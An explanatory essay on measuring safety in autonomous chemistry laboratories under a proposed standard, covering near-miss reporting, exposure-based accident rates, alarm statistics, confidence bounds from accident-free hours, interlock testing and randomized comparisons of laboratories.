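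### Sharing near misses

Laboratories will have many more near misses than accidents, so shared near-miss reports could reveal a fault before it injures anyone. *Safe-SDL* suggests an international reporting system, which would resemble those in aviation and nuclear power. The organization that runs it should have no power to punish the laboratories that report. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report to NASA, which does not regulate them.

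The standard first has to define which events laboratories should report. If the software that checks plans rejects 50 a day, those rejections are routine, and reporting them all would make the important events hard to find. The standard could count an event as a near miss if an interlock acts during real work, a machine passes a safety limit, or a person has to step in to prevent harm. Each report should give the type of equipment, the planner's version, the command, the protection that acted, and how long it took to act. It can leave out the compound the laboratory was trying to make.

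Removing a laboratory's name may not make its report anonymous, because there are so few advanced autonomous laboratories. Anyone in the field might recognize one from its equipment, such as three mobile robots and an unusual furnace. The organization could combine reports every three months and omit identifying details that do not help prevent another accident. If a fault could hurt people elsewhere, the organization should send a warning at once. Laboratories willing to publish a fuller account could submit it to *ACS Chemical Health & Safety*, which accepts analyses of accidents and near misses.

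A rise in reports can mean that a laboratory has become more dangerous or that its staff are reporting more of the problems that occur. Automatic records help to distinguish the two. Suppose the equipment logs show 50 interlock trips in one year, of which staff reported ten. The next year, the logs show 40 trips, of which staff reported 20. Reports doubled even though there were fewer trips, because staff reported half of them instead of a fifth. A university that judged its laboratories only by the number of reports would penalize this one even though it had improved.

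### Exposure hours, response times and false alarms

Accidents should be counted relative to how much dangerous work the laboratory did. *Safe-SDL* suggests measuring safety incidents per hour of operation, sorted by severity. The hours should include only time when the equipment could cause harm, such as when the reactor is hot or the robot arm has power. If a laboratory is open for 8,000 hours a year but heats its reactor for only 2,000, one reactor fire in a year is a rate of one per 2,000 hours of exposure. Dividing by 8,000 would make the reactor look four times safer. Laboratories should also record attended and unattended hours separately, because a standard that prevents accidents when staff are present may not prevent them when the equipment runs unattended.

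*Safe-SDL* also proposes measuring the time from detecting a hazard to starting a protective action. Averages can hide the most important failures. If nine interventions take two seconds each and one takes ten minutes because an alarm went to a former student's telephone, the average is about 62 seconds, which is far from any of the actual times. The laboratory should report the slowest response and explain it. It should also measure the time before detection where it can, since a fast relay does not help if the sensor took an hour to detect the heat.

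*Safe-SDL* measures false alarms as the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags as unsafe. Even when this share is low, most alarms can be false. If a laboratory carries out 1,000 operations a week and ten are dangerous, a system that wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones produces about 50 false alarms. If it also catches nine of the ten dangerous operations, about 85 percent of its alarms are false, and staff will soon expect every alarm to be a mistake.

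The list of measures in *Safe-SDL* has no figure for hazards that the system misses. It needs one, because a laboratory can reduce false alarms by making its sensors less sensitive. Auditors can measure misses with harmless tests. They might submit 100 plans that break a limit, or warm a sensor to the trip temperature, and count how often the system fails to respond. A laboratory should publish its false alarms and misses together.

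### How many accident-free hours are enough

Laboratories will be tempted to cite a year without accidents as proof of safety. A short calculation shows why one year is not enough. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of none in *n* hours is:

P(no accidents) = e^(−rn)

The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so the 95 percent upper bound is:

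r = 3/n

If a laboratory runs for 8,000 hours in a year without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on its accident rate is about 3/8,000 per hour, or three accidents a year. The true rate may be far lower, but one year without an accident does not rule out an average of three a year.

To show a rate below one accident per 100,000 hours, the laboratory would need 300,000 accident-free hours. At 8,000 hours a year, that takes 37.5 years. If an accident occurs, it takes longer.

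| Accidents during the period | 95 percent upper bound on the rate | Hours needed to show fewer than 1 per 100,000 | Years for one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 474,000 | about 59 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630,000 | about 79 |

Pooling data makes this practical, since thirty similar laboratories would together reach 300,000 hours in 15 months. But the result would be an average, which could look safe even if one of the laboratories were dangerous. The laboratories would also have to agree on what counts as an accident and report every one, since leaving out a single accident would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

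Changing the planner also makes the accident rate harder to estimate. If a laboratory replaces its planner every three months, it gets only about 2,000 hours with each version. Having no accidents in that time is consistent with a rate of as many as 12 accidents a year. Hours from an older planner are useful evidence about the relay and the cooling, but weak evidence about the new planner's decisions.

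Testing the protection gives results much sooner. Suppose 25 laboratories use the same kind of heater cutoff and test it every month. If all 300 tests in a year succeed, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the chance that the cutoff fails when needed. If a reactor overheats ten times a year, the cutoff should then fail at most about once in ten years, or 1.25 uncontrolled events per 100,000 hours. That is close to the target after one year of testing.

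That estimate depends on the tests resembling real emergencies. A technician who warms a clean sensor on a bench may miss a fault that appears when residue covers the sensor. The same fault might also overheat the reactor and disable the cutoff, so the two failures would not be independent. The laboratory should therefore investigate every real interlock trip and compare it with the test results.

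### Comparing laboratories fairly

A society could avoid much of the selection problem by planning the comparison before laboratories adopt the standard. A funder might choose 40 volunteer laboratories and draw lots to decide which 20 adopt the standard this year and which 20 adopt it next year. Because both groups want to join and chance decides the order, the laboratories that wait show what would have happened without the standard, such as improvements in planners. All 40 should install the same automatic logging at the start, or the first group will appear to have more problems just because it records more of them.

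Accidents would still be too rare to show whether the standard works. If the waiting group had four accidents and the adopting group had two, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 69 percent of the time. With 60 serious interlock trips in one group and 30 in the other, the figure would be only about 0.2 percent, provided that no single laboratory caused most of the trips.

Auditors would also have to check that the adopting laboratories had not switched off their interlocks. They could visit both groups unannounced, test the cutoffs and run the on-call drill. The society should publish its main measures and the date of the analysis in advance, so that nobody can pick out a favorable result later. It should publish the results even if the standard made no difference, and the committee can then remove the clauses that take time without making anyone safer.
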